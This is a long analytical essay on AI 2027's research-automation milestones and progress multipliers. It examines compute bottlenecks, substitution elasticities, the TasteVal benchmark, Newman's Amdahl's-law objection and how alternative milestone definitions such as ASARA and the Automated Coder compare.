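With α = 0.58, the gain is 5.3, close to the published multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland derived the 5 differently, from a list of guessed improvements, so the agreement gives their figure some support. The support is weak because the same small group supplied the judgements behind both figures.

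The equation also treats the coders' speed separately from their number. With α = 0.58, making the coders 30 times as fast raises throughput 3.3-fold. Then increasing their number 30-fold raises throughput by a further factor of 1.6.

The ceiling has little effect on these results. With α = 0.58, a company would need about 140,000 times its original serial labour to reach half of the ceiling of 32, and returns to labour diminish long before that. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a much stronger limit, ρ = −0.4, which lowers the ceiling to about 6 and matches Oberfield and Raval's estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing. With equal weights, changing ρ from −0.155 to −0.4 lowers the ceiling 15-fold, but the gain from multiplying labour by 164 falls by less than half, from 7.8 to 4.2. People who disagree about whether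 AI progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips can therefore still hold similar views about the first milestone.

The same equation can be used to check the slow-corporations argument. With α = 0.58, dividing NormalCorp's labour by 154 makes research 13 times slower, which roughly matches Greenblatt and Lifland's guess for SlowCorp. Multiplying its labour by 162 makes research only 5.2 times as fast. Even weak complementarity makes the speedup from adding labour less than half the slowdown from removing it, which contradicts the third premise. Better workers could make up part of the difference: applying the takeoff forecast's factor of 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best would bring AutomatedCorp to about 13 times NormalCorp's pace, still short of Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess of 20.

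The aliens' question is harder to settle. Under the equation, a company that lost nine-tenths of its chips would keep 53% of its speed if it were like SlowCorp and 40% if it were like NormalCorp. In principle, people could find out which company's position is closer to their own by asking researchers how they would cope with fewer chips. But the answers in Kokotajlo and Lifland's Slack poll varied far too widely to distinguish 53% from 40%.

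### Evidence from what companies buy

Some sceptics of a rapid speedup would reject the equation because it measures experiments by total compute. One of them says, in the comments on the slow-corporations argument, that research is limited by how many experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its latest models. Chips have multiplied since AlexNet, but models have grown too, so the number of such experiments may hardly have changed. If so, past growth in compute doesn't show that research can absorb a large change in the ratio of labour to experiments.

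Greenblatt finds it implausible that smaller experiments teach so little. He adds that a company with fast AI researchers could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. He estimates that using about 1,000 times less training compute would set the company back by a bit over four years of algorithmic progress, which fast researchers might make up. His critic replies that some advances depend on scale. For example, researchers could hardly have developed reasoning models or tool use through experiments on models the size of GPT-2, because those models weren't capable enough to show whether the methods worked.

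Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested both views on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They examined how the companies responded as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by buying much more computing per employee, they can presumably use it in place of labour. If they keep computing and staff in nearly fixed proportions, they probably need both.

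Whitfill and Wu summarise this response as the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company increases its compute per employee by σ%. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The AI Futures Project's ρ of −0.155 corresponds to a σ of 0.87. Whitfill and Wu's data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

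| What counts as the research input | Estimated σ | Standard error | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | Labour can readily replace compute |
| Number of experiments at the scale of the latest models | −0.10 | 0.18 | Labour cannot replace experiments |

A negative σ is impossible in the paper's model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The two results come from the same spending data, in which wages became a smaller share of the companies' spending. Each unit of computing became cheaper relative to wages, but each experiment at the scale of the latest models became more expensive because the models grew so quickly. Spending a larger share on computing as it gets cheaper suggests that companies are substituting it for labour, while spending a larger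 share on experiments as they get more expensive suggests that companies can't do without them.

The difference matters for a 30-by-30 workforce. With equal weights on labour and compute, 164 times the labour would increase research effort 57-fold if σ were 2.58, but would not increase it at all if σ were zero.

The data are too weak to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption implies that the number of experiments at the largest scale never changed, and they warn that it could make their estimate for such experiments badly wrong. Their headcounts include staff who do no research, and they had to estimate many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources.

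Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every alternative analysis, but σ for total research compute fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. The lower value would make labour and compute weak complements, and it is close to the AI Futures Project's 0.87. The estimate for experiments at the largest scale stayed near or below zero in every analysis.

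Whitfill and Wu both later contributed to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls these findings "inconclusive". It also cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. Whitfill and Wu's ratio would give experiments 25%. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since the 90% includes any training that did not directly produce a public model. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect Whitfill and Wu's estimates, but one that changed over time would. Nobody has published the figures needed to check for such a change.

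In Whitfill and Wu's equations, a company could also escape the limit if its researchers became better at predicting large-scale results from small-scale tests. If a test at a thousandth of the scale is equally informative, the company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu hold the factor for this ability constant, which assumes that AI researchers would be no better at such predictions than people are. A superhuman AI researcher might well be better at them, but the definition of a superhuman coder doesn't require it.

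### More thinking for each experiment

A company with far more labour than chips could use the labour to decide which experiments to run. The benchmark *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how much an AI can gain this way on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI being tested describes an experiment in words, a separate AI coder implements it on a single H100, and the first AI studies the results and proposes the next experiment. The coder is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in programming ability don't affect the scores.

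Each attempt may last up to 120 hours and use up to 40 hours of chip time. Only time when the chip is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so the researcher can think without restriction within the 120 hours. The test is therefore a small version of the situation in AI 2027, where the supply of experiments is fixed and thought is plentiful.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and took the best attempt at each task as the baseline. Their main measure, the compute multiplier, is the baseline's chip time divided by the chip time the AI needs to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

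One test measured the effect of extra thinking by running an earlier model, Opus 5.0, at several levels of effort. In the most demanding version, "Super-Think", the model had to keep generating tokens while an experiment ran, until it reached 200,000 or the experiment finished.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Experiments cancelled per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0, low effort | 0.58 | 0.39 to 0.93 | 0.27 |
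| Opus 5.0, medium effort | 0.97 | 0.58 to 1.81 | 0.35 |
| Opus 5.0, maximum effort | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.25 |
| Opus 5.0, Super-Think | 2.11 | 1.47 to 2.96 | 3.40 |
| Best human experts | 1.00 | | 5.38 |

Raising the model's thinking effort from low to maximum clearly helped, making it 2.2 times as efficient with its chip time. The last step, from maximum effort to Super-Think, may have brought no further gain. On six tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn used to compare the two directly, Super-Think was 1.38 times as efficient, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 2.18. It also raised the total cost by 53%.

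The cancelled experiments suggest that the extra thinking helped partly by leading the model to stop some experiments early. Under Super-Think, the model often wrote numerical predictions before an experiment and listed the outcomes that would make it stop early. The result is consistent with Kokotajlo and Lifland's factor of 1.2 to 2 for less waste, but the model also read more widely under Super-Think, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not measure the effect of early stopping separately.

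For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed a factor of 2 to 8 for the amount of thought behind each decision. TasteVal can't confirm a range that large, because even its most thorough setting only has one model think for somewhat longer. A workforce with 30 agents for every researcher could compare many independent plans for each experiment, but Jaffe and Sherburn did not test this.

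An accurate enough prediction can make an experiment unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main study, given the earlier results in the same attempt. The best models have closed about half of the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend continued, models would close 90% of the gap by about October 2030. Even with perfect predictions, a company would need experiments to discover things nobody had thought to predict.

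Faster progress to a known standard also doesn't guarantee much better final results. Opus 5.5 matched the experts using less than half their chip time, but with the full 40 hours, its improvement over a simple starting solution was only 14% larger than theirs. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the research literature in 540 submissions by 18 models, or in the human experts' submissions.

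The tasks also give a quick and accurate score after every experiment, which makes them easier to learn from than most research at a leading company. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. All the experiments ran one at a time on one chip, so they provide no direct evidence about whether results from small experiments hold for large models, which is the main point in dispute between Greenblatt and his critics.

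### Coding output and research speed in 2026

AI companies have begun to use much more AI labour in their own research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. The growth figure alone doesn't show whether the share now exceeds the 5% in AI 2027's definition. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI workers for research.

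At Anthropic, lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. People estimate smaller gains in their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model reports about 4 times. Cunningham and colleagues consider the upward trend clear but the size of these gains hard to interpret.

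In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) treats code as one input to research, alongside thinking, writing, experiments and communication. The value of extra code then depends on how much of research is coding and on whether more code makes the other activities more or less valuable. METR uses the same family of equations as the AI Futures Model, including the Cobb-Douglas form, in which ρ is zero and there is no ceiling.

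These equations give similar results for the gains seen so far but very different ones for AI 2027's workforce. The table assumes that coding labour and everything else have equal weight, and that everything else stays constant.

| ρ | Gain from 8 times the coding labour | Gain from 164 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.8x | 12.8x | None |
| −0.155 (AI Futures Model) | 2.6x | 7.8x | 88x |
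| −0.4 (US manufacturing) | 2.3x | 4.2x | 5.7x |

An eightfold increase in coding labour would speed up research by between 2.3 and 2.8 times under all three. To tell them apart, a company would have to measure its research speed to within about 10%, but the available estimates range from 1.4 to 4. Lines of code are also a poor measure of labour, because an AI may write more code than necessary, or code that nobody would have paid an engineer to write. If the true increase in labour were smaller than eightfold, the predictions would be even closer together.

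The total number of AI chips has also grown, by about 3.3-fold a year according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, and staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year. AI workers have therefore arrived along with many more experiments and many more people to direct them. A company's actual rate of progress includes the effect of the new chips, but the progress multiplier excludes it.

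Cunningham and colleagues try to remove that effect by estimating whether AI progress would keep accelerating if staff and compute stopped growing. They measure AI capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They assume that the efficiency of algorithms grows in proportion to research effort, and that raising efficiency by a factor of about 2.7 adds 6.5 points. Each point would then have to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared.

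The 9% has been rising, so a shortage of experiments is not yet obviously limiting the gains from better AI. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to fall if AI labour becomes plentiful and experiments do not. They also leave out research taste, which Jaffe and Sherburn add to the calculation. On TasteVal, each additional point on the index has recently made experiment compute go about 15% further. If real research showed the same gain, the acceleration could sustain itself under most of Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, but only at a company where AI directed every experiment and no research money went to human staff. If a third of the money still went to people, the acceleration could sustain itself only under the more optimistic of those assumptions.

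None of these figures comes from a workforce as large and fast as AI 2027's definition requires, and the systems behind the 2026 gains are also less skilled than it requires. People still choose most of the experiments and check much of the code, which limits the agents. The 2026 gains may therefore understate what the full workforce could do. They could also overstate it, because the easiest savings in chip time would come first.

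A company could directly test whether experiments limit progress by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues think this would be expensive, but AI labour could make it cheaper, since a company can change a team's number of agents without hiring anyone. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute and with both. Kokotajlo and Lifland polled people only about compute, so their results could not show whether those who needed more compute also needed more researchers.

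## Whether the multipliers are true by definition

How fast a company's research goes depends on how much labour and how much compute it has, and AI 2027's definitions specify the labour: 30 agents for every researcher, each 30 times as fast as the best person. A forecaster who asks how much a superhuman coder would speed up research has therefore already put a large part of the answer into the question. That is the case for calling the multipliers partly true by definition, and it is easier to assess when written as a ratio. If *f* gives the pace of research for a given amount of labour *L* and experiment compute *C*, then

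multiplier = *f*(*L* with AI, *C*) / *f*(*L* without AI, *C*).

The milestone's definition sets the amount of labour with AI. The rules for the multiplier set the amount of labour without AI and the amount of compute, which are both projections for the fictional OpenBrain. Only *f* has to come from evidence, because definitions don't determine how much faster research goes when labour grows and the supply of experiments doesn't.

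### Coding, research and the date

The forecast that superhuman coders will make research five times as fast from March 2027 combines claims about coding, research and timing, and each needs a different kind of support.

Kokotajlo and Lifland say that coding with a superhuman coder is "definitionally" at least 30 times as fast. No experiment could refute this, because a system that fell short of 30 would not count as a superhuman coder. Their working figure of 100 could be wrong, since it is partly a guess.

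The claim that a superhuman coder would make research 5 times as fast starts from the 30-fold coding speed and adds facts about how research works. If faster coding only saved time, a company that spent 90% of each research cycle on coding would go 7.7 times as fast, and coding would have to fill 83% of the cycle to give a multiplier of 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland get most of their 5 from better use of chips instead, and any of their guesses about those gains could be wrong. If a company ran a superhuman coder and measured a speedup of 2, the estimate of 5 would be wrong, but the company would still have reached the milestone.

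The claim about the date is wholly empirical. The definition specifies what would count as a superhuman coder, but not whether anyone will build one. The takeoff forecast assumes that one arrives in March 2027, so its reasoning about multipliers doesn't support that date.

The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is likewise defined as doing all research labour, including the choice of experiments, 30 times as fast. Its multiplier of 25, however, depends on polls, interviews and guesses about what that labour could achieve with the same chips.

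### Four cases

Skill, milestone and multiplier are different things, although they usually rise together in the forecast. They stop rising together when a company differs from the one in the definition. The table compares four such companies with one that has a superhuman coder and uses it as AI 2027 describes.

| Case | Skill | Superhuman coder milestone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model at a company with a tenth of the chips | Same | Not reached | Same on AI 2027's rules; the company's own speedup is smaller |
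| A brilliant system that is too costly to copy | Higher | Not reached | Possibly large, through better choice of experiments |
| A merely competent system that is fast and cheap | Lower | Not reached, unless repeated attempts make up for the lack of skill | Above 1, but people disagree about how far |
| A company that moves compute from experiments to agents | Same | Still reached | Same on AI 2027's rules; the company's own speedup can fall |

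The poorer company, from the earlier example, can run only three agents per researcher on 5% of its compute. Under the AI Futures Model's equation for experiment throughput, agents would make research roughly 5.3 times as fast at the rich company and 3.2 times as fast at the poorer one. The poorer company's research would then be only about 1.3 times as fast as the rich company's was without agents. These estimates assume that research with a tenth of the compute runs at 40% of the speed, and that the parallelisation exponent is 0.5.

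The costly system is a realistic possibility. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* suggests that the first AIs able to replace remote workers may be expensive to run and therefore scarce, and that companies would use them first where salaries are highest, as in AI research. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* listed the compute needed to run agents among the possible obstacles to automation in practice, particularly if the agents ran their own experiments.

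Suppose such a system has better judgement than any human researcher, but 5% of the company's compute is enough to run only ten copies at human speed. The system would not reach the milestone, because the definition requires 50,000 fast agents. Yet it might speed up research a great deal if the staff let it choose their experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that choosing experiments *N* times as valuable multiplies progress by *N*, whatever happens in the rest of the process. If ten copies could review enough proposals to make the company's experiments three times as valuable, the multiplier would be 3 with hardly any extra labour.

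The opposite case is a system that is competent and cheap to run. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that speeding up human researchers can bring large gains without new inventions in machine learning. The useful tasks it lists include turning instructions into code, working out what a researcher meant, and running experiments while fixing minor faults, none of which requires the skill of the company's best coder.

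Steve Newman, a software engineer best known for Writely, which became Google Docs, is more doubtful. In a discussion where he posted as snewman, another participant suggested that nearly free junior staff who worked ten times as fast, at all hours, could plausibly speed things up tenfold. Newman replied that the senior people would be overwhelmed by setting tasks and checking results. He said he had never been the only technical lead of a team that was more than about five times as productive as he was alone. He allowed that AI research might be different, because experimental code doesn't have to meet the standard of code that a company will maintain for years.

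Running many copies can also make up for some lack of skill, because an agent may keep the best of several copies' attempts. If a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, ten attempts will include at least one success 89% of the time. The gain is smaller if the copies make the same mistakes, and it disappears if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. But where checking is easy, a company with enough compute could bring a mediocre model up to the definition's standard, so skill and deployment are not completely separate.

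Suppose the last company, which already has a superhuman coder, runs more copies of it. The company still meets the milestone, which depends only on what it *could* do, but its research may slow down. If agents use 5% of the compute and experiments use 10%, moving half of the experiments' share to the agents doubles the number of agents and halves the experiment compute. By the same equation, the speedup falls from 5.3 to 4.0. Moving half of the agents' compute to experiments instead would leave the speedup almost unchanged, at 5.4. The published multiplier holds experiment compute fixed, so it applies to a company that has not moved compute from experiments to agents.

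### Why every company has the same baseline

Kokotajlo and Lifland use a fixed baseline, so the multiplier doesn't change in the cases of the poorer company and the shifted compute, and a company can't raise its figure by dismissing staff or buying chips. The throughput equation shows how large those effects could be without the fixed baseline. If a company with a speedup of 5.3 dismissed nine-tenths of its researchers, it would lose very little of its total labour, because the agents do nearly all the work. But the remaining staff would go at only about 60% of the old pace if they worked unaided, so the speedup measured against them would rise to 8.7. If the company instead kept the same people and agents but had ten times the experiment compute, the speedup would rise from 5.3 to 6.9.

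A company can still get closer to the milestone itself by buying chips, though not by firing people. Even with a fixed baseline, the multipliers depend on the two factors of 30. If the forecasters had chosen different numbers, every company's multiplier would have changed together.

### One definition and many estimates

The strongest evidence against the definitional argument is that the definition did little to bring forecasters into agreement. Lifland and Jurkovic used the same definition of the superhuman coder, and their 80% intervals for its multiplier together span 2 to 40. The five researchers in Forethought's interviews also considered a single scenario, and their estimates of overall progress ranged from about 2 to 20 times the present pace. People who understood the definition and still disagreed by a factor of 10 or 20 can't have been deriving their estimates from it alone, and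 what they disagreed about was *f*.

The counterargument is that each of these people would have given a different answer if the definition had used different numbers. Someone who expects a speedup of 20 from 30 copies at 30 times human speed would expect less from three copies at three times human speed. A wide range of estimates shows that the definition doesn't fix the result, but it doesn't show that the definition has no effect on it.

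One table shows both points. It applies the AI Futures Model's equation to three possible definitions, under three views of how much a shortage of compute hinders research. It covers only coding labour and leaves out any gain from better research taste.

| Speed left with a tenth of the experiment compute | 10 agents per researcher at 10x | 30 at 30x | 100 at 100x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5x | 10.6x | 19.3x |
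| 40% | 3.4x | 5.3x | 7.8x |
| 26% | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.6x |

The definition varies across each row of the table, and the view of compute varies down each column. For a company that keeps 40% of its speed, going from 10 agents at 10x to 100 at 100x multiplies the speedup by 2.3. With 30 agents at 30x, going from the most pessimistic view of compute to the most optimistic multiplies it by about seven. Over these ranges, the speedup depends more on the open question about experiments than on the numbers chosen for the definition.

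The choice of numbers makes a 3.5-fold difference in the top row but almost none in the bottom row, where a company that is very short of experiments can't do much with additional coders. How far the multiplier is true by definition is therefore partly an empirical question, and people who expect severe compute bottlenecks have the least reason to worry about it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's published multiplier of 5 would still hold if the definition changed modestly, but not if it allowed only one agent per researcher, running at human speed, because that would leave too little labour for most of the savings they list.

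### Newman's objection from Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, describes how the slow parts of a process limit the whole. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest continues at its old speed, the whole goes

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Even with infinitely fast AI, a company that automates 90% of its work can go no more than ten times as fast as before.

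In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman applied this to the multipliers. He argued that AI research involves many activities, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and that some will be harder to automate than others. In the discussion that followed, he gave an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload. If AI gives no real help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays at human speed and progress can't go more than 100 times as fast. That would rule out the multiplier of 250 for the superintelligent AI researcher. Newman called a speedup of 2,000 "pricing to perfection", because it requires AI to accelerate every activity, even the minor ones.

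The takeoff forecast already contained an answer to such objections. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI that is superhuman at choosing experiments and worse than people at implementing them. If implementation takes half the researchers' time, Amdahl's law seems to limit the speedup to a factor of 2. But the company could still progress more than twice as fast, because it would learn more from each experiment. Newman thought this treated progress as a product of two factors, when it depends on many activities that can't all compensate for one another. He also expected AI to become good at choosing experiments only well after it became good at implementing them.

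His point about timing is a good one for the superhuman coder, whose definition and multiplier both leave out the choice of experiments. It is weaker against the SAR, which must be able to choose experiments as well as the best human researcher to count as an SAR.

Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the slow-corporations argument, then questioned Newman's interpretation of the milestones and proposed reading each one as a statement about whichever skill would hold research back most. On this reading, a superhuman coder has to outdo research engineers at every purely engineering task, and an SAR has to outdo human researchers at everything they do, including "whatever task would otherwise bottleneck". In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman writes that comments by both Kokotajlo and Lifland appear to support this interpretation.

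Lifland, one of AI 2027's authors, allowed that an SAR could be worse than people at some activities, but not at many and not by much, because it still has to do the whole job of the best researcher 30 times as fast. He said the definitions cover everything that researchers and engineers at AI companies now do to make AI better at AI research, and his instinct was to leave out most of what other people do, such as collecting data.

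Whether the multipliers are true by definition depends on the deployment terms as well as on breadth of skill. Greenblatt pointed out that even if SARs were only as good as people at Newman's ten difficult activities, and extra workers didn't help with them, each agent would still do them 30 times as fast. The remaining 1% of the work would then take a thirtieth of the time, which raises the limit on the multiplier from 100 to 3,000. The speed in the definition is therefore enough to move the limit from well below AI 2027's highest multiplier to above it.

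No definition can shorten the time an experiment spends running. Greenblatt illustrated this with pure mathematics, which he assumed needs no compute. If someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them at 1,000 times human speed, he would expect mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times as fast, however many different tasks it involves. He concluded that an argument against large multipliers in AI research has to be about compute and show that better researchers couldn't work around a shortage of it. He thought much better taste and perfect implementation could make a fixed amount of experiment compute more than 100 times as useful.

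Newman accepted the correction and withdrew his expectation that Amdahl's law would limit progress once a company had reached each milestone, though he still found the highest multipliers hard to believe. He suspected that improving a model involves more than thinking about algorithms, writing code and analysing data, and he knew of no public attempt to list all the activities involved. Lifland thought such a list would matter less than Newman supposed, because he expected AI to improve fairly evenly across skills.

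### Trading the date against the multiplier

The broad reading protects the multipliers from Amdahl's law by making the milestones harder to reach. In his comments, Newman thought that 1.5 to 10 years was too short for human researchers to get from a superhuman coder to an SAR if "AI researcher" covers the full range of activities, and that the multipliers should be smaller if it covers a narrower range.

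Suppose AI research consists of ten activities that take equal amounts of time. Every six months, AI learns to do another of them at 30 times human speed, until it has learned nine. The tenth is harder, and AI takes another three years to learn it. A forecaster could describe this history in two ways, leaving aside any shortage of compute.

| Definition of the milestone | Date reached | Speedup at that date |
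|---|---|---|
| AI does nine of the ten activities | After 4.5 years | 7.7x |
| AI does all ten activities | After 7.5 years | 30x |

Both rows describe the same events. The definition determines which point on the curve is called the milestone, but doesn't change how fast AI learns or how fast research goes in any particular year. After accepting the broader definitions, Newman likewise wrote that the shape of the acceleration would not necessarily change, even though he might now expect the milestones to take longer.

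The number and speed of the agents involve the same tradeoff. If the definition required only ten agents per researcher at ten times human speed, it would be easier to meet, and Lifland and Jurkovic would allow less time for reducing running costs, but the multiplier at the milestone would be lower.

Errors in the multipliers can also offset errors in the estimates of how long people alone would need. The calendar time between two milestones is roughly the human-only time divided by the multiplier, so it would not change if both were twice as large as they should be. Greenblatt thought both were too high and expected a somewhat slower takeoff on balance, which implies that he considered the error in the multipliers larger.

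Whether the broad definitions make AI 2027's early dates implausible depends on how evenly AI skills develop. Lifland argues that a coding project of several months has few intermediate results that can be checked automatically. To complete one, an AI would have to plan, judge vague requirements and notice when it was on the wrong track, the same skills that make other research hard to automate. On this view, the remaining research skills should follow soon after the ability to carry out long coding projects.

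Newman drew a less encouraging conclusion from the same argument. If a superhuman coder needs all of those skills, it must be close to a general intelligence, and AI companies have to build it without a superhuman coder's help. In a later Second Thoughts essay, *When Decades Become Days*, he argued that engineers spend much of their time on work other than coding, so AI that automated 80% of their work would need far wider abilities than the systems of 2025 had. Even that would not make research five times as fast, because progress also depends on chips and data. A multiplier of 5 would require either much more automation or better choices of experiment.

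Newman's essay includes better research taste as a way to reach a multiplier of 5, but the definition of the superhuman coder doesn't require it. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead propose using abundant coding labour to waste less compute, which requires a narrower set of abilities than Newman has in mind. This route could therefore reach 5 sooner than he expects, if the guessed compute savings are real.

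### Combining the wrong date with the wrong multiplier

Either row of the table for the ten activities gives a consistent forecast on its own. The error is to combine the date from one row with the speedup from the other, which produces a forecast that research will be 30 times as fast after only 4.5 years.

With AI 2027's milestones, the easiest way to make this error is to take the date from evidence about skill alone and the multiplier from a definition that also assumes many fast copies. Suppose a new model matches a company's best engineer on a demanding set of coding tasks. This doesn't establish that the superhuman coder has arrived or that research will now go five times as fast, because the test doesn't measure how many agents the company can run or how quickly they work. If the company can run one agent per researcher at human speed, its coding labour doubles. With the same settings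 as before, the AI Futures Model's equation then gives a speedup of about 15%, compared with 5.3-fold for the full workforce. The agents' higher skill would add something to the 15%, but much less than the difference between the two figures.

Lifland and Jurkovic avoid the error by making cost and speed a separate gap that AI must cross before it counts as a superhuman coder. Anyone who borrows the multiplier of 5 has to estimate when AI will meet the same requirements for skill, cost and speed together. A forecaster with evidence only about skill needs a different multiplier, based on how many agents the company could run on the predicted date, and how fast.

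Newman's exchange with Greenblatt shows that the same error can occur with breadth of skill. Coding benchmarks measure performance on a fairly narrow range of well-specified tasks, while the SAR's multiplier of 25 applies to an AI with almost no weak points in any area of research. A date extrapolated from the benchmarks should not be paired with that multiplier unless there is also evidence that AI will have the other skills by then.

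## Other ways to define the same milestones

AI 2027 defines its first milestones largely by the workforce a company could run. A forecaster could instead define a milestone by the people AI could replace, the share of research it has taken over, the tasks it can do, or how much faster research goes. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also uses a fixed workforce to define its milestone, ASARA. The AI Futures Project switched to a replacement test, the Automated Coder, in December 2025. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, tracks the share of research that AI has automated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on an "automated research intern", defined by a type of task. Anthropic has a threshold of a sustained 2x acceleration attributable to AI.

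A hypothetical system shows how much these definitions differ. It matches a company's best coder at every kind of coding but has no special talent for choosing experiments. It works at human speed and costs as much as a person, and 5% of the company's compute is just enough to run one agent per human coder.

| Milestone | What the definition fixes | What it leaves to be estimated | Does the imagined system meet it? |
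|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, April 2025 | Skill, task speed, number of agents, compute share | Date and multiplier | No |
| ASARA | Average skill at all research, thinking speed, number of AIs | Date, multiplier and running cost | No |
| Automated Coder | Output equal to that of the human coders, compute share | Date, multiplier, number and speed of agents | Yes |
| Superhuman coder, December 2025 | Output equal to that of a far larger and faster human workforce | Date, multiplier, number and speed of agents | No |
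| 99% automation | Share of research tasks that AI can do | Date, effect on the pace of research, and how to measure the share | No, it might reach 50% |
| Automated research intern | Type and length of task | Date, multiplier, reliability, speed, cost and number | Probably |
| Sustained 2x acceleration | The multiplier | Date, and the skill and workforce needed | Probably not |

### A fixed workforce

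ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation") is AI that can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. AI 2027 uses the same two numbers, but it measures speed by how long a task takes, while Davidson and Houlden measure how fast the system thinks. A system that thought 30 times as fast as a person but needed more steps to finish a task would be fast enough for ASARA but too slow for the superhuman coder. ASARA also sets a lower bar for skill, because its systems have to match the company's researchers on average, while AI 2027 compares its agents with the best coder or the best researcher.

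ASARA has to do a researcher's whole job, while the superhuman coder only has to code. A company could reach either milestone without the other. Davidson and Houlden place ASARA below the superhuman AI researcher and think it is probably closer to the superhuman coder. Their definition doesn't limit the share of compute the system can use, so a company could reach ASARA with a system that needed half the company's chips to run. The model built on this definition assumes that compute for experiments stays constant.

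Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that much of their definition was a choice. A company could automate its research with systems slightly better than its staff, or with a million far better ones. They considered definitions ranging from a 10-fold increase in research labour to a 100,000-fold one. With a weak definition, the forecast would start slowly and miss the help from growing compute, while with a strong one, much of the acceleration would happen before the company reached the milestone. They settled on 30 times 30, or 900, and say the most important thing is to pick one definition and keep to it.

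Their simplest estimate of ASARA's effect shows how much that choice matters. It assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of labour and that the parallelisation exponent is 0.6. Thirty times the speed then makes research 5.5 times as fast, and 30 times as many workers multiplies that by 2.8, for a total of 15. Under the same assumptions, a 10-fold increase in labour would give a speedup of 2 if it all came from extra workers, and a 100,000-fold increase would give 316 if it all came from speed. Two forecasters who make the same assumptions about how research works could therefore publish speedups that differ by a factor of more than 150.

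Davidson and Houlden's other estimates for ASARA range from 10 to 28 and reuse much of the evidence behind AI 2027's multipliers. One estimate, 21, multiplies Kokotajlo and Lifland's factors of 7 for speed and 3 for numbers, without the later adjustments for skill and diversity. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

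A company can check the number of copies more easily than most other parts of a definition. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. With eight-hour days, that is about 25 hours of agent time, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. AI 2027 and ASARA both require 30. OpenAI's count covers most but not all use of coding agents, and it includes managers and infrastructure staff among the researchers. It doesn't measure how fast or skilled the agents are.

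### Replacing the human coders

The Automated Coder (AC) has to do the work of a project's entire coding staff. Under the exact test, which the AI Futures Project gives in a footnote, a present-day AI project that replaced all its human coders with the AC would go as fast as it would with human coders and no AIs. The project may use 5% of its compute to run the AC.

The definition covers only how much the agents get done, not how many there are or how fast they work. Because the test takes place in the present, a company presumably can't get closer to this milestone by buying chips, though it can get closer to AI 2027's superhuman coder that way.

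The imagined system only just meets the definition. If the company replaced its coders with it, research would go about as fast as it did with human coders and no AI, so the definition guarantees a speed multiplier of only 1. If the company also kept its coders, the doubled coding labour would speed up research by only about 15% under the AI Futures Model's throughput equation, plus some further gain from the agents' higher skill.

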